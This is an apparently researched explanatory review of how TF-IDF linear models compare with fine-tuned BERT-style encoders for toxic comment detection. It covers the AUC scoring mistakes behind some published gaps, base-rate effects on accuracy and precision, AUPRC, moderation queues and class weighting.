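Bonetti and colleagues timed their models on a rented virtual machine. The first two columns below show their measurements, and the other two scale those measurements up.

| Model | Training time per tweet | Scoring time per tweet | Training on 100,000 tweets | Scoring a million tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38 µs | 14 µs | About 4 seconds | 14 seconds |
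| BERTweet | 11,192 µs per pass | 5,754 µs | About 75 minutes for four passes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

BERTweet takes about 400 times as long to score a tweet and more than 1,000 times as long to train. Bonetti and colleagues conclude that a gain of less than one point of F1 doesn't justify the extra time. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a company wanted a fast tool to include in its services, but the ratios make BERTweet seem less practical than it is. It scores a tweet in six thousandths of a second, which is too fast for anyone posting a comment to notice, and it trains in just over an hour, which a site might need to do a few times a year.

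Even very large volumes of comments are manageable. Kumar, Kalpana and colleagues report in *AI-Model for Probabilistic Assessment and Classification of Harmful Digital Content* that a fine-tuned BERT scored 134 comments a second on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. (The logistic regression they also evaluate takes BERT's output as its input, so the paper's scores don't help compare BERT with TF-IDF models.) At that speed, one machine could handle about 11.6 million comments a day. Perspective's peak load of 500 million requests a day would need about 43 such machines if the requests arrived evenly, and more in practice. Logistic regression, at the speed Bonetti and colleagues report, could in principle handle that load on one machine. At a single newspaper or forum, a machine running either model would be idle most of the time.

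Prompted language models need far more computation than fine-tuned transformers such as BERT-base. The larger Llama in the TRuST comparison has 70 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many as BERT-base, and computation per token grows roughly in proportion. The model also has to read the instructions with every comment. Prompting may still cost less on a small forum than paying people to label several thousand comments for fine-tuning, but on a busy site the total cost of running the model soon exceeds the cost of labelling.

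Another traditional advantage of linear models is that moderators can see why a comment was flagged. Xiang and colleagues tested this by showing annotators the three highest-scoring words from logistic regression and from their improved BERT, without saying which was which. On the toxic comments where the annotators agreed, they preferred BERT's words in 54% of cases and logistic regression's in 24%. Logistic regression often picked words that were merely frequent in toxic comments. The improved BERT could provide these words only because it scores each word piece separately, whereas a standard fine-tuned encoder returns one number for the whole comment.

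## Why do some published comparisons show a very large gap?

Two papers that compare a TF-IDF linear model with BERT on Civil Comments report AUC gaps of 0.19 and 0.30. On the Wikipedia comments, the gap was 0.004. Most of the difference probably comes from mistakes in running or scoring the linear model. In one paper, the linear model's AUC matches that of an ordinary logistic regression scored on its yes/no decisions instead of its probabilities. In the other, the linear model does worse than chance on some comparisons, which suggests a fault in the code or the data.

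Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained three models on 1.6 million comments and tested them on 300,000. The models were logistic regression on TF-IDF features, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and BERT. The table gives each model's AUC on all test comments, then its subgroup AUC, which uses only comments that mention a given group.

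| Comments | TF-IDF logistic regression | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.669 | 0.783 | 0.848 |
| Black | 0.674 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| White | 0.693 | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| Muslim | 0.670 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Jewish | 0.657 | 0.845 | 0.894 |
| Female | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.957 |
| Mental illness | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.926 |
| Male | 0.730 | 0.870 | 0.926 |
| Christian | 0.707 | 0.888 | 0.929 |

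In *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization*, Khan (2023) trained both models on 80% of the same dataset and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression got an overall AUC of 0.56, and BERT got 0.86. The abstract gives "accuracy" figures of 57.1% and 89%, but these are almost certainly not accuracies. They match the paper's generalised mean AUC, 0.57 and 0.89, which combines the overall AUC with three subgroup measures. An accuracy of 57.1% would also be far below the 92% that a classifier gets on this data by flagging nothing.

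### AUC from yes/no decisions

*A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* (2018) notes that a convenient way to compute AUC is to count the pairs in which the toxic comment outscores the non-toxic one. By convention, a tie counts as half. Ties are rare when the scores are probabilities, but yes/no decisions take only two values, so a large share of the pairs are ties.

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, stand for recall. The toxic comment wins a pair when the model flags it and leaves the non-toxic one alone. The two tie when the model flags both or neither. Adding the wins and half the ties gives

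$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

In the earlier example with an AUC of 0.83, two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags one of the two toxic comments and one of the three non-toxic ones, and the AUC calculated from those decisions is 0.58. The model is the same, but the calculation ignores that 0.4 is higher than 0.2 and 0.1.

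If the score is computed from yes/no decisions, a model that catches 50% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones gets (1 + 0.50 − 0.02)/2 = 0.74. Bikkanur and Zorian report the same score for their linear model. Their paper does not state that they used yes/no decisions, but the score supports a strong inference that they did, because another paper gives the recall and precision of the same kind of model on the same dataset.

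Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, ran a standard TF-IDF logistic regression on Civil Comments with five-fold cross-validation. The model's AUC was 0.9488, and at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was 50% and its precision 79%. About 80 of every 1,000 comments are toxic, so the model catches 40 of them and wrongly flags about 11 of the other 920. That is an FPR of 1.2%, and the formula then gives an AUC of 0.744. A sound linear model on this dataset can therefore score 0.949 or 0.744, depending on whether the AUC is calculated from its probabilities or its yes/no decisions.

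It is easy to compute AUC from yes/no labels instead of probabilities by mistake. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, logistic regression has one method that returns labels and another that returns probabilities, and the AUC function accepts either. Neural networks usually return probabilities by default, so the mistake tends to lower only the linear model's score. BERT's AUC of 0.930 is very unlikely to have come from yes/no labels, because that would require a recall above 86%, and the best model that Vaidya and colleagues tested had a recall of 59% at a threshold of 0.5.

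A student project on half of the same dataset shows what happens when every model seems to have the same handicap. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, describe the output of their TF-IDF logistic regression as binary, either 0 or 1. Its AUC was 0.74. Their best network on TF-IDF features scored 0.76 and their LSTM 0.75, so the large neural advantage disappears. (The LSTM itself returned a probability, but its AUC is so low for this dataset that they probably rounded its output too.)

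Reichert and colleagues then retrained the models on 200,000 comments, half of them toxic, and the logistic regression's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. They concluded that rebalancing improves classification, but the scoring mistake may have produced a false finding here, as well as hiding how good the linear model was. A model trained on a higher share of toxic comments gives higher probabilities, so it flags more comments at the same threshold and its recall goes up. That raises an AUC computed from decisions even if the model ranks comments exactly as before. The reported error rates fit this explanation. If the false-negative rates are shares of all comments, which is the only reading that fits the AUC, the logistic regression missed about half of the toxic comments before rebalancing and about a third afterwards.

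### The gap with a sound linear score

In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) trained 16 neural networks on the same 310,000 comments for three passes each. The encoders, including ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet, all had AUCs between 0.979 and 0.982, averaged over six labels. Even the weakest network, a small transformer designed for images and trained from scratch on text, reached 0.951.

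These scores make the 0.930 that Bikkanur and Zorian report for BERT look low too. In a second experiment, which tested the effect of leaving comments about identities out of the training data, they also trained a BERT on an ordinary mix of comments, and it scored 0.970. They say that it had 360,975 training comments, but the rows of their table add up to 1,290,227. Since 360,975 is exactly a fifth of the dataset, it may be the size of a test set. Either way, the second BERT had less training data than the first and still scored 0.04 higher. Its subgroup AUCs were on average only 0.005 higher, so the first model may have been about as good and its overall score wrong.

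| Source | TF-IDF logistic regression | Recurrent network | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikkanur and Zorian, first experiment | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| Bikkanur and Zorian, second experiment | – | – | 0.970 |
| Khan | 0.56 | – | 0.86 |
| Reichert and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.75 | – |
| Vaidya and colleagues | 0.949 | 0.964–0.970 | – |
| Duchêne and colleagues | – | 0.975 | 0.979–0.982 |

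On Civil Comments, the sound linear score of 0.949 and the encoder scores of 0.970 to 0.982 suggest a gap of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. This estimate is rough because the scores come from different splits, and the encoder scores are averages over six labels, some of which are easier to predict than toxicity. The linear model was also plain, and adding character n-grams and some tuning would probably narrow the gap, as they did on the Wikipedia comments. Still, the encoder's lead seems to be several times larger here than on Wikipedia. At 0.949, the linear model misorders about 5% of pairs, while BERT at 0.970 misorders 3%, which is about two-fifths fewer mistakes. That improvement is worthwhile, but much smaller than the gap between the published scores of 0.740 and 0.930.

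### Worse than chance

Yes/no decisions can't explain the linear scores Khan reports. The paper's subgroup tables use two further measures, both from Borkan and colleagues. Each compares comments that mention a group with the background, the test comments that don't. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the AUC on toxic background comments and non-toxic comments about the group. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the AUC on non-toxic background comments and toxic comments about the group. In the table, LR is the TF-IDF logistic regression.

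| Group | LR subgroup | LR BPSN | LR BNSP | BERT subgroup | BERT BPSN | BERT BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Female | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.956 |
| Christian | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Muslim | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| White | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Jewish | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
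| Black | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Mental illness | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Eight of the linear model's nine BNSP AUCs are below 0.5, the value expected from random scoring, and the ninth is 0.50. The model scores a harmless comment that doesn't mention Christians higher than a toxic comment about them 63% of the time. If these AUCs came from yes/no decisions, the formula would mean that the model flags toxic comments about Christians less often than harmless background comments. Computing AUC from decisions discards information, but that does not by itself push a working classifier below chance.

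Khan's linear model also errs in an odd direction. In Vaidya and colleagues' counts for Civil Comments, comments that mention any of these groups except Christians are toxic more often than average, so a model that learns from the data should tend to score them too high. That lowers BPSN and leaves BNSP high, which is the pattern in the BERT columns and in every model for which Duchêne and colleagues report both figures. Khan's linear model has the reverse pattern and seems to give comments about the groups lower scores, whether or not they are toxic. It also separates toxic from harmless comments better for gay people than for men or women, while BERT in the same paper does worst on comments about gay people.

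The paper doesn't give enough detail to identify the fault. Building a new vocabulary from the test comments is a common mistake that can produce nearly random scores, because the model then applies each learned weight to the wrong word. A lack of tuning is a less likely cause, since Khan searched over settings for the logistic regression and gave toxic comments extra weight in training.

The BERT figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper defines the generalised mean AUC as the average of the overall AUC and the three subgroup measures, with each subgroup measure first averaged over the nine groups. Given the subgroup values in the table, a generalised mean of 0.89 for BERT would require an overall AUC of about 0.90 or more, rather than the reported 0.86. Khan concludes that BERT beats logistic regression on BPSN and BNSP in every group, but the two models tie on BPSN for Black people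 and for gay people. Those ties don't show that the linear model works well, because it gets a decent BPSN just by scoring comments about the groups low. None of these results is useful evidence about how TF-IDF models and BERT compare.

### When BERT is the weak side

A badly run BERT can make a linear model look better than it should. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linear Classifier* on six collections of legal texts from a public benchmark. They trained a linear SVM on single-word TF-IDF features and adjusted the threshold of each label by cross-validation. They fine-tuned BERT as many practitioners would, on the first 512 tokens of each document. The scores below are micro-F1, the F1 over all label decisions pooled, in percent.

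| Texts | Average length in words | Linear SVM | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT on segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases, task A | 1,662 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| Human rights cases, task B | 1,662 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 78.8 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| EU laws | 1,204 | 74.7 | 70.8 | – |
| Contract provisions | 113 | 86.2 | 87.0 | – |
| Terms of service | 33 | 95.1 | 95.4 | – |

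On the human rights cases, BERT trailed by six or seven points because it did not process most of the text. Tuning its learning rate, input length and dropout added only about one point. Lin and colleagues then used a set-up from the study that introduced the benchmark. It splits each document into as many as 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, runs BERT on each one and combines the results with a second, smaller transformer. This put BERT about two points ahead of the SVM on both human rights tasks, but the SVM was still eight points ahead on the Supreme Court opinions. On the first human rights task, the basic SVM took 28 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while BERT took five hours on four graphics cards, including the search over settings.

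The comparison somewhat favored the linear models, which were trained on the training and validation data together, while BERT used the validation data only to choose its settings. When Lin and colleagues trained BERT on both, its score on the EU laws rose from 70.8 to 75.6, slightly above the SVM's.

Length is seldom the problem with toxic comments, which Vaidya and colleagues found to average about 51 words in Civil Comments. The legal results are still relevant because a baseline that took half a minute to train showed that BERT's scores on the human rights cases were too low, which would not have been obvious from those scores alone.

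Poorly chosen training settings can lower a model's score as much as cutting off the text. In a survey of methods published up to May 2026, Scherp and colleagues collected the scores that different papers report for the same BERT-base model on the same data and split. Accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 73.5% on a set of medical abstracts and from 76.1% to 86.9% on a set of movie reviews. The lowest scores on both sets came from one paper that didn't state its learning rate. Scherp and colleagues suspect the rate was too high, but the paper also used special preprocessing, which may have contributed to the low scores.

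Accuracy also varied a good deal between the linear models. On the medical abstracts, logistic regression reached 61.1%, and an SVM on runs of up to three words reached 69.3%. Using real results from the same test set, an author could report a 12-point lead for BERT by comparing its best score with logistic regression, or a nine-point deficit by comparing its worst score with the SVM.

Researchers who propose a new method have an obvious incentive to leave older ones untuned, though Scherp and colleagues allow that this may often be accidental. These datasets are for classifying topics and opinions, not toxicity, and the abstracts dataset has only 3,357 training examples, so the swings on Civil Comments may well be smaller. The encoders that Duchêne and colleagues trained on Civil Comments scored within 0.003 of one another.

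### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both models should train on the same comments and predict the same test comments. Scherp and colleagues left dozens of papers out of their comparison because those papers used different data splits, changed the number of classes or trained on fewer examples. These mismatches are easy to miss when researchers copy baseline scores from earlier work.

Tuning should be equally thorough on both sides. For an encoder, the main settings are the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. For a linear model, they are the penalty on large weights, the vocabulary size and the kind of n-gram. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) ran an automated search over TF-IDF settings on Jigsaw toxicity data, and the best result came from runs of three to five characters within words, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 terms. A comparison that uses only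 whole words for the linear model therefore probably understates how well it can perform. The same paper tried Doc2Vec, an older way of turning a text into a vector, but did not tune it because its initial performance was unsatisfactory. That is an understandable way to save time, but an untuned score is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, has a stronger baseline than most. Its logistic regression uses single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters, with thresholds chosen on validation data. It scored 0.868 (macro-averaged), compared with 0.911 for HerBERT, a Polish BERT model. A naive Bayes classifier on the same features scored only 0.717, so the gap would have looked about 4.5 times as large if that had been the only baseline. HerBERT and the logistic regression both did much worse on a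 test set from a different source, where HerBERT led by 0.034.

If the comparison uses F1, each model also needs its own threshold, chosen on validation data. Duchêne and colleagues fixed every threshold at 0.5. The model with the highest micro-F1 (0.596) was a convolutional network, although its AUC of 0.966 was lower than every encoder's, which means it was worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The encoder with the best AUC had a micro-F1 of 0.552. It flagged too many comments at that threshold, partly because the training data contained far more toxic comments than the test data.

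Fine-tuning results also vary by chance, because the new output layer starts from random weights and the comments arrive in random order. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary. *A little goes a long way* (2020) compares word and character logistic regression with BERT at detecting threats from scarce data, repeating each experiment 30 times and reporting confidence intervals. It computes F1 from the predicted classes and reports AUC separately.

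Repeated training doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. With 300,000 test comments, an AUC of 0.95 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.002 by a standard approximation, so chance can't explain a gap of 0.19. Subgroups contain fewer comments, so their margins are larger. In their second experiment, Bikkanur and Zorian had 1,529 comments that mention Jewish people, of which perhaps 160 were toxic. BERT's AUC of 0.891 on those comments has a margin of error of about 0.03, which is as large as many of the differences between groups in their table.

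Finally, the AUC has to be computed from the model's scores. When a paper reports recall and FPR alongside AUC, a reader can check this by calculating (1 + recall − FPR)/2. If the result equals the reported AUC, the authors probably used yes/no decisions instead. If the paper doesn't report those rates, an AUC far below 0.95 for a linear model on Civil Comments is reason enough to ask for the code.

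## How does the rarity of toxic comments affect the comparison?

Toxic comments are rare on most sites, and the same classifier scores differently depending on how rare they are. About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so a program that flags nothing is right 92% of the time. Accuracy therefore leaves little room to distinguish a TF-IDF linear model from a fine-tuned encoder. A test sample that is half toxic can instead make a small difference between two models look several times larger than it would be on a real site.

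### The majority guess

The majority guess gives every comment the more common label, harmless, so it flags nothing. Compared with that guess, a classifier gains one right answer for each toxic comment it flags and loses one for each harmless comment it flags. It is therefore more accurate only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of the comments it flags are toxic, and many useful classifiers don't meet that condition.

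In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on Wikipedia comments, then tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments.

| | Wikipedia | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments labelled toxic | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority guess | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy of BERT | 92.3% | 96.3% |
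| AUC of BERT | 0.973 | 0.780 |

BERT's accuracy went up by four points on the unfamiliar site, although its AUC shows that it had become much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Accuracy rose because toxic comments were rarer there. Against the majority guess, BERT went from two points above to one point below. (The 2.5% is lower than the usual 8% for Civil Comments, probably because Kivlichan and colleagues required a larger share of raters to agree.)

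Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, hand-labelled posts from gaming communities, mostly about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Fewer than one in twenty of the Reddit posts were toxic.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective API | 93% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 90% | 10% |
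| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 78% | 78% |

As expected of a classifier for Chinese, COLD detected none of the toxic English posts, but it was still more accurate overall than Perspective, which detected 39% of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one detected a tenth of the toxic posts and the other more than three-quarters.

Class-weighted training is a common reason for a useful model to fall below the majority guess. It multiplies the penalty for errors on toxic comments by some number $w$. If $p$ is the probability an unweighted model would give, the weighted model's probability $p'$ is roughly

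$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The usual "balanced" setting gives the two classes equal total weight, which on Civil Comments means $w = 0.92/0.08 = 11.5$. A weighted score of 0.5 then corresponds to an unweighted probability of 0.08. The model therefore flags comments with a 10% chance of being toxic, and 90% of such comments are harmless. Suppose the model catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 comments, 800 of them toxic, it flags 720 toxic and 920 harmless ones, and its accuracy is 90.0%. Khan trained both models with balanced weights, so even if the paper's 89% for BERT were an accuracy, it would not by itself show that the model was bad.

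### Two models at three base rates

Suppose model A catches 60% of toxic comments and model B catches 70%, and both wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. Among the same 10,000 comments, A catches 480 toxic comments and B catches 560, and each flags 184 harmless comments. The middle column of the table shows their scores on this sample, and the other columns show their scores on samples with fewer or more toxic comments.

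| | 1% toxic | 8% toxic | 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority guess | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| Accuracy, A | 97.62% | 94.96% | 79% |
| Accuracy, B | 97.72% | 95.76% | 84% |
| Precision, A | 23.3% | 72.3% | 96.8% |
| Precision, B | 26.1% | 75.3% | 97.2% |
| F1, A | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| F1, B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

If the base rate is $\pi$, accuracy is $\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$. The two models differ only in recall, where B is 10 points higher, so B's lead in accuracy is 10 points times the base rate. This lead is 0.1 points when 1% of comments are toxic, 0.8 points at 8%, and 5 points at 50%.

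The gap in F1 between the models is steadier, at 0.05 to 0.07, but the scores themselves vary widely with the share of toxic comments. The same classifier can have an F1 of 0.34 on one site and 0.74 on another. Precision varies even more. About three in four of the comments that A flags are toxic when 8% of all comments are toxic, but fewer than one in four are when the share is 1%.

Although balancing the test sample exaggerates differences in recall, it understates differences in FPR. Halving A's FPR to 1% without changing its recall would raise its precision from 72.3% to 83.9% on the sample with 8% toxic comments, but only from 96.8% to 98.4% on the half-toxic sample.

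### Results from a balanced Wikipedia sample

Georgakopoulos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Toxic Comment Classification*, used the Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle challenge and counted a comment as toxic if it had any of the six labels. They randomly discarded non-toxic comments until half of the remaining comments were toxic, then trained on 80% of this sample and tested on the other 20%. They repeated this 20 times.

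The study's best convolutional network had an accuracy of 91.2% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 8.3%, and 8.3% of the comments it flagged were harmless. The best word-count model, a support vector machine (SVM) on TF-IDF vectors, had an accuracy of 81.1% and an FPR of 15.9%, and 16.7% of the comments it flagged were harmless. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR, so these figures imply a recall of 90.7% for the network and 78.1% for the SVM. Recall and FPR can then be used to estimate how each model would perform on ordinary traffic.

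| | Network, half toxic | Network, 8% toxic | SVM, half toxic | SVM, 8% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 91.6% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Share of flagged comments that are harmless | 8.3% | 51% | 16.7% | 70% |

If 8% of comments were toxic, both models would be less accurate than labeling every comment non-toxic, and more than half of the network's flags would be wrong. Even 8% is high for Wikipedia, where Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in only 0.9% of randomly chosen talk-page comments. If toxic comments were that rare, about nine in ten of the network's flags would be wrong. A higher threshold would make both models more precise, but the results on balanced data don't show how much recall would fall.

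The network had a much lower false positive rate than the SVM and would still lead by eight points of accuracy if only 8% of comments were toxic, so balancing the data is not the main reason for its lead. A weak SVM baseline is a more likely explanation. Georgakopoulos and colleagues dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 1% of the comments, which would remove most insults, and left the SVM at its software's default settings. On the unbalanced Kaggle data, van Aken and colleagues found that a convolutional network and a logistic regression on character n-grams both scored a macro-F1 of 0.776.

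Researchers still test on balanced samples. *Optimus* (2025), for example, evaluates toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, on 12,000 toxic and 12,000 non-toxic texts. This is reasonable for measuring recall and false positive rate, as long as readers don't expect the same accuracy or precision on a real site.

### AUC and the precision-recall curve

AUC does not depend on the base rate, because it measures how often a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one, regardless of how many there are of each. Randomly discarding non-toxic comments changes it only by chance. This makes AUC the safest of the common measures for comparing results across samples, but an improvement that a site would never notice can raise it as much as one that matters to the site.

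AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. Suppose model B's recall is 10 points higher than A's at every FPR up to 4%, and equal to A's beyond that. B's AUC is then higher by 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, about the same as BERT's lead over the tuned NB-SVM in the Kaggle challenge. At an FPR of 2%, B would catch 80 more of the 800 toxic comments in every 10,000. But a lead of 0.004 could also come from FPRs above 50%, where no site would set its threshold. The AUCs alone don't show where BERT's lead comes from, so it might matter a lot to a moderator or not at all.

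The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under it, often written AUPRC, is roughly the average of the precision values measured with the threshold at each toxic comment's score. This area gives most weight to the top of the ranking. For example, if five comments ranked from highest to lowest score are harmless, toxic, toxic, harmless, harmless, the AUC is 0.67 and the average precision is 0.58. If the order is toxic, harmless, harmless, toxic, harmless, the AUC is still 0.67 but the average precision is 0.75.

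Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend the precision-recall curve when one class is rare, because people easily misread a low FPR as meaning that few flags are wrong. They also point out that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate. This baseline is 0.5 on a balanced sample and 0.08 on Civil Comments, so AUPRCs from different datasets are not comparable.

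In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that AUPRC is generally better for rare classes. They prove that correcting any misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. Whether that is desirable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a site's main concern is missing threats, toxic comments with low scores matter, however rare threats are. AUPRC can also favour improvements for groups whose comments are toxic more often.

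Both arguments seem right. AUPRC suits a site that acts only on the highest scores, as some do because toxic comments are rare and moderators have little time. The two measures can differ widely. The BERT that Kivlichan and colleagues tested on Civil Comments had an AUC of 0.78, which looks poor, but its AUPRC was 0.67, when random scores would have given 0.025. This suggests that the model ranked more than half of the toxic comments near the very top and scored the rest little better than at random.

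### What a moderation queue needs

Moderators can usually read only a fixed number of comments a day, so the most useful measures for them are the share of those comments that are toxic and the share of all toxic comments that they reach. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured both for hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. They labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on one day in 2022 in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

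The detectors' AUPRC averaged 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to detectors failing to distinguish offensive language from hate, and to datasets that cover the wrong targets. Some of the drop may also come from the rarity of hate, because AUPRC falls with the base rate even if the detector ranks posts equally well. Despite the low AUPRC, reading the 1% of tweets that the detectors scored highest would have caught 20 to 40% of the hate for most languages and countries, whereas a random 1% would catch about 1%. Catching more than 80% would have required people to read at least 10% of tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English.

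The best order for the queue depends on what happens to the comments nobody reads. If the classifier decides those alone, moderators can help more by reading the comments it is least sure about, with scores near 0.5, than the ones it is sure are toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues simulated both orders with several variants of BERT, assuming that moderators never make mistakes. On Wikipedia comments, having moderators read the least certain comments instead of the highest-scoring ones improved the combined AUC of moderators and classifier more than any change of model did. A site choosing between a linear model and an encoder might therefore gain more by changing which comments its moderators read first.

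Checking a live system takes two samples, because flagged comments reveal only its precision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 83.7% of a sample of posts labelled by the social network's moderation service were harmful. In a random sample of live posts, however, the service had caught only 22.2% of the harmful ones. (Its labels cover nudity and self-harm as well as abuse, and for the label "rude" its precision was only 50.9%.)

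When toxicity is very rare, even the random sample needs careful interpretation. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), annotators found 4 toxic conversations among 4,800 that a language model had judged non-toxic. That is only 0.083%, but if 0.5% of all conversations were toxic, the model would have missed about one in six of the toxic ones.

### Class weights, resampling and thresholds

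A developer can respond to the rarity of toxic comments by giving them more weight in training, discarding some non-toxic comments (undersampling), or repeating toxic comments or generating new ones (oversampling). The developer can instead train on the unchanged data and adjust the classification threshold afterwards.

For logistic regression, moving the threshold seems to achieve nearly everything that resampling or reweighting does. Repeating each toxic comment is equivalent to multiplying its weight, since both multiply its penalty. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending real ones, did not raise the AUC of logistic regression. These methods improved the balance between catching cases and raising false alarms only as much as a new threshold did, and they made the predicted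 probabilities much too high. Later studies of clinical prediction models, one covering 1,566 models, found much the same.

Medical data usually have far fewer variables than a TF-IDF vector, so the result may not apply exactly. A linear model can't fit every comment, and class weights influence which errors it makes, so they can change the weights of individual words as well as the general level of the scores. Undersampling has a more obvious drawback, because balancing Civil Comments would mean discarding 91% of the harmless comments, including most of the examples that could teach the model the harmless uses of a word like "stupid".

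An encoder can fit almost every training comment if it trains for long enough, and class weights then stop mattering because there are no errors left to trade off between classes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this for image classifiers and for BERT on paraphrase recognition. With extreme weights, however, BERT took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four, so the weights still have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning. The size of that effect depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton also tried undersampling on images and found that it had a lasting effect.

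Class weights and oversampling can also reduce accuracy when training runs long. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT on a version of Civil Comments with 7.85 non-toxic comments for each toxic one. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of comments, divided by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity group. With class weights or oversampling, worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed, probably because BERT had begun to memorise the few toxic comments it saw so often. Undersampling avoided the collapse, and a mixture of mild undersampling and oversampling did best. Stopping training early also seemed to prevent most of the collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar drop on Civil Comments when the balancing takes identity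 groups into account.

Another option for neural networks is focal loss, which shrinks the penalty for comments that the model already classifies confidently. In its common form, it cuts the penalty to 1% of its usual size when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. When Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT this way, its accuracy on Wikipedia comments rose from 92.3% to 94.8% while its AUC stayed at 0.973. It ranked the comments about equally well, so most of the accuracy gain probably came from where the scores fell relative to the threshold. On Civil Comments, the AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.801, but the probabilities became less accurate. *MUTEX* (2026), which marks toxic words in Urdu, found almost no difference between focal loss (an F1 of 59.4%) and class weights (60.0%).

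Some new models combine several of these methods, which makes their results hard to interpret. Mohammad (2025) reports in *CoGate-LSTM* that a small recurrent network trained with SMOTE and a weighted focal loss reached a macro-F1 of 0.881 on the Kaggle comments, 0.069 higher than a fine-tuned BERT. The two models also differ in design and inputs, so the gap doesn't show how much the corrections for rarity contributed.

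Threshold tuning works the same way for a linear model and an encoder, and it makes the site's priorities explicit. If missing a toxic comment is $k$ times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is $1/(1+k)$. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. Balanced weights on Civil Comments imply that one miss is as bad as 11.5 wrong flags, and probably few developers who choose that setting have considered this.

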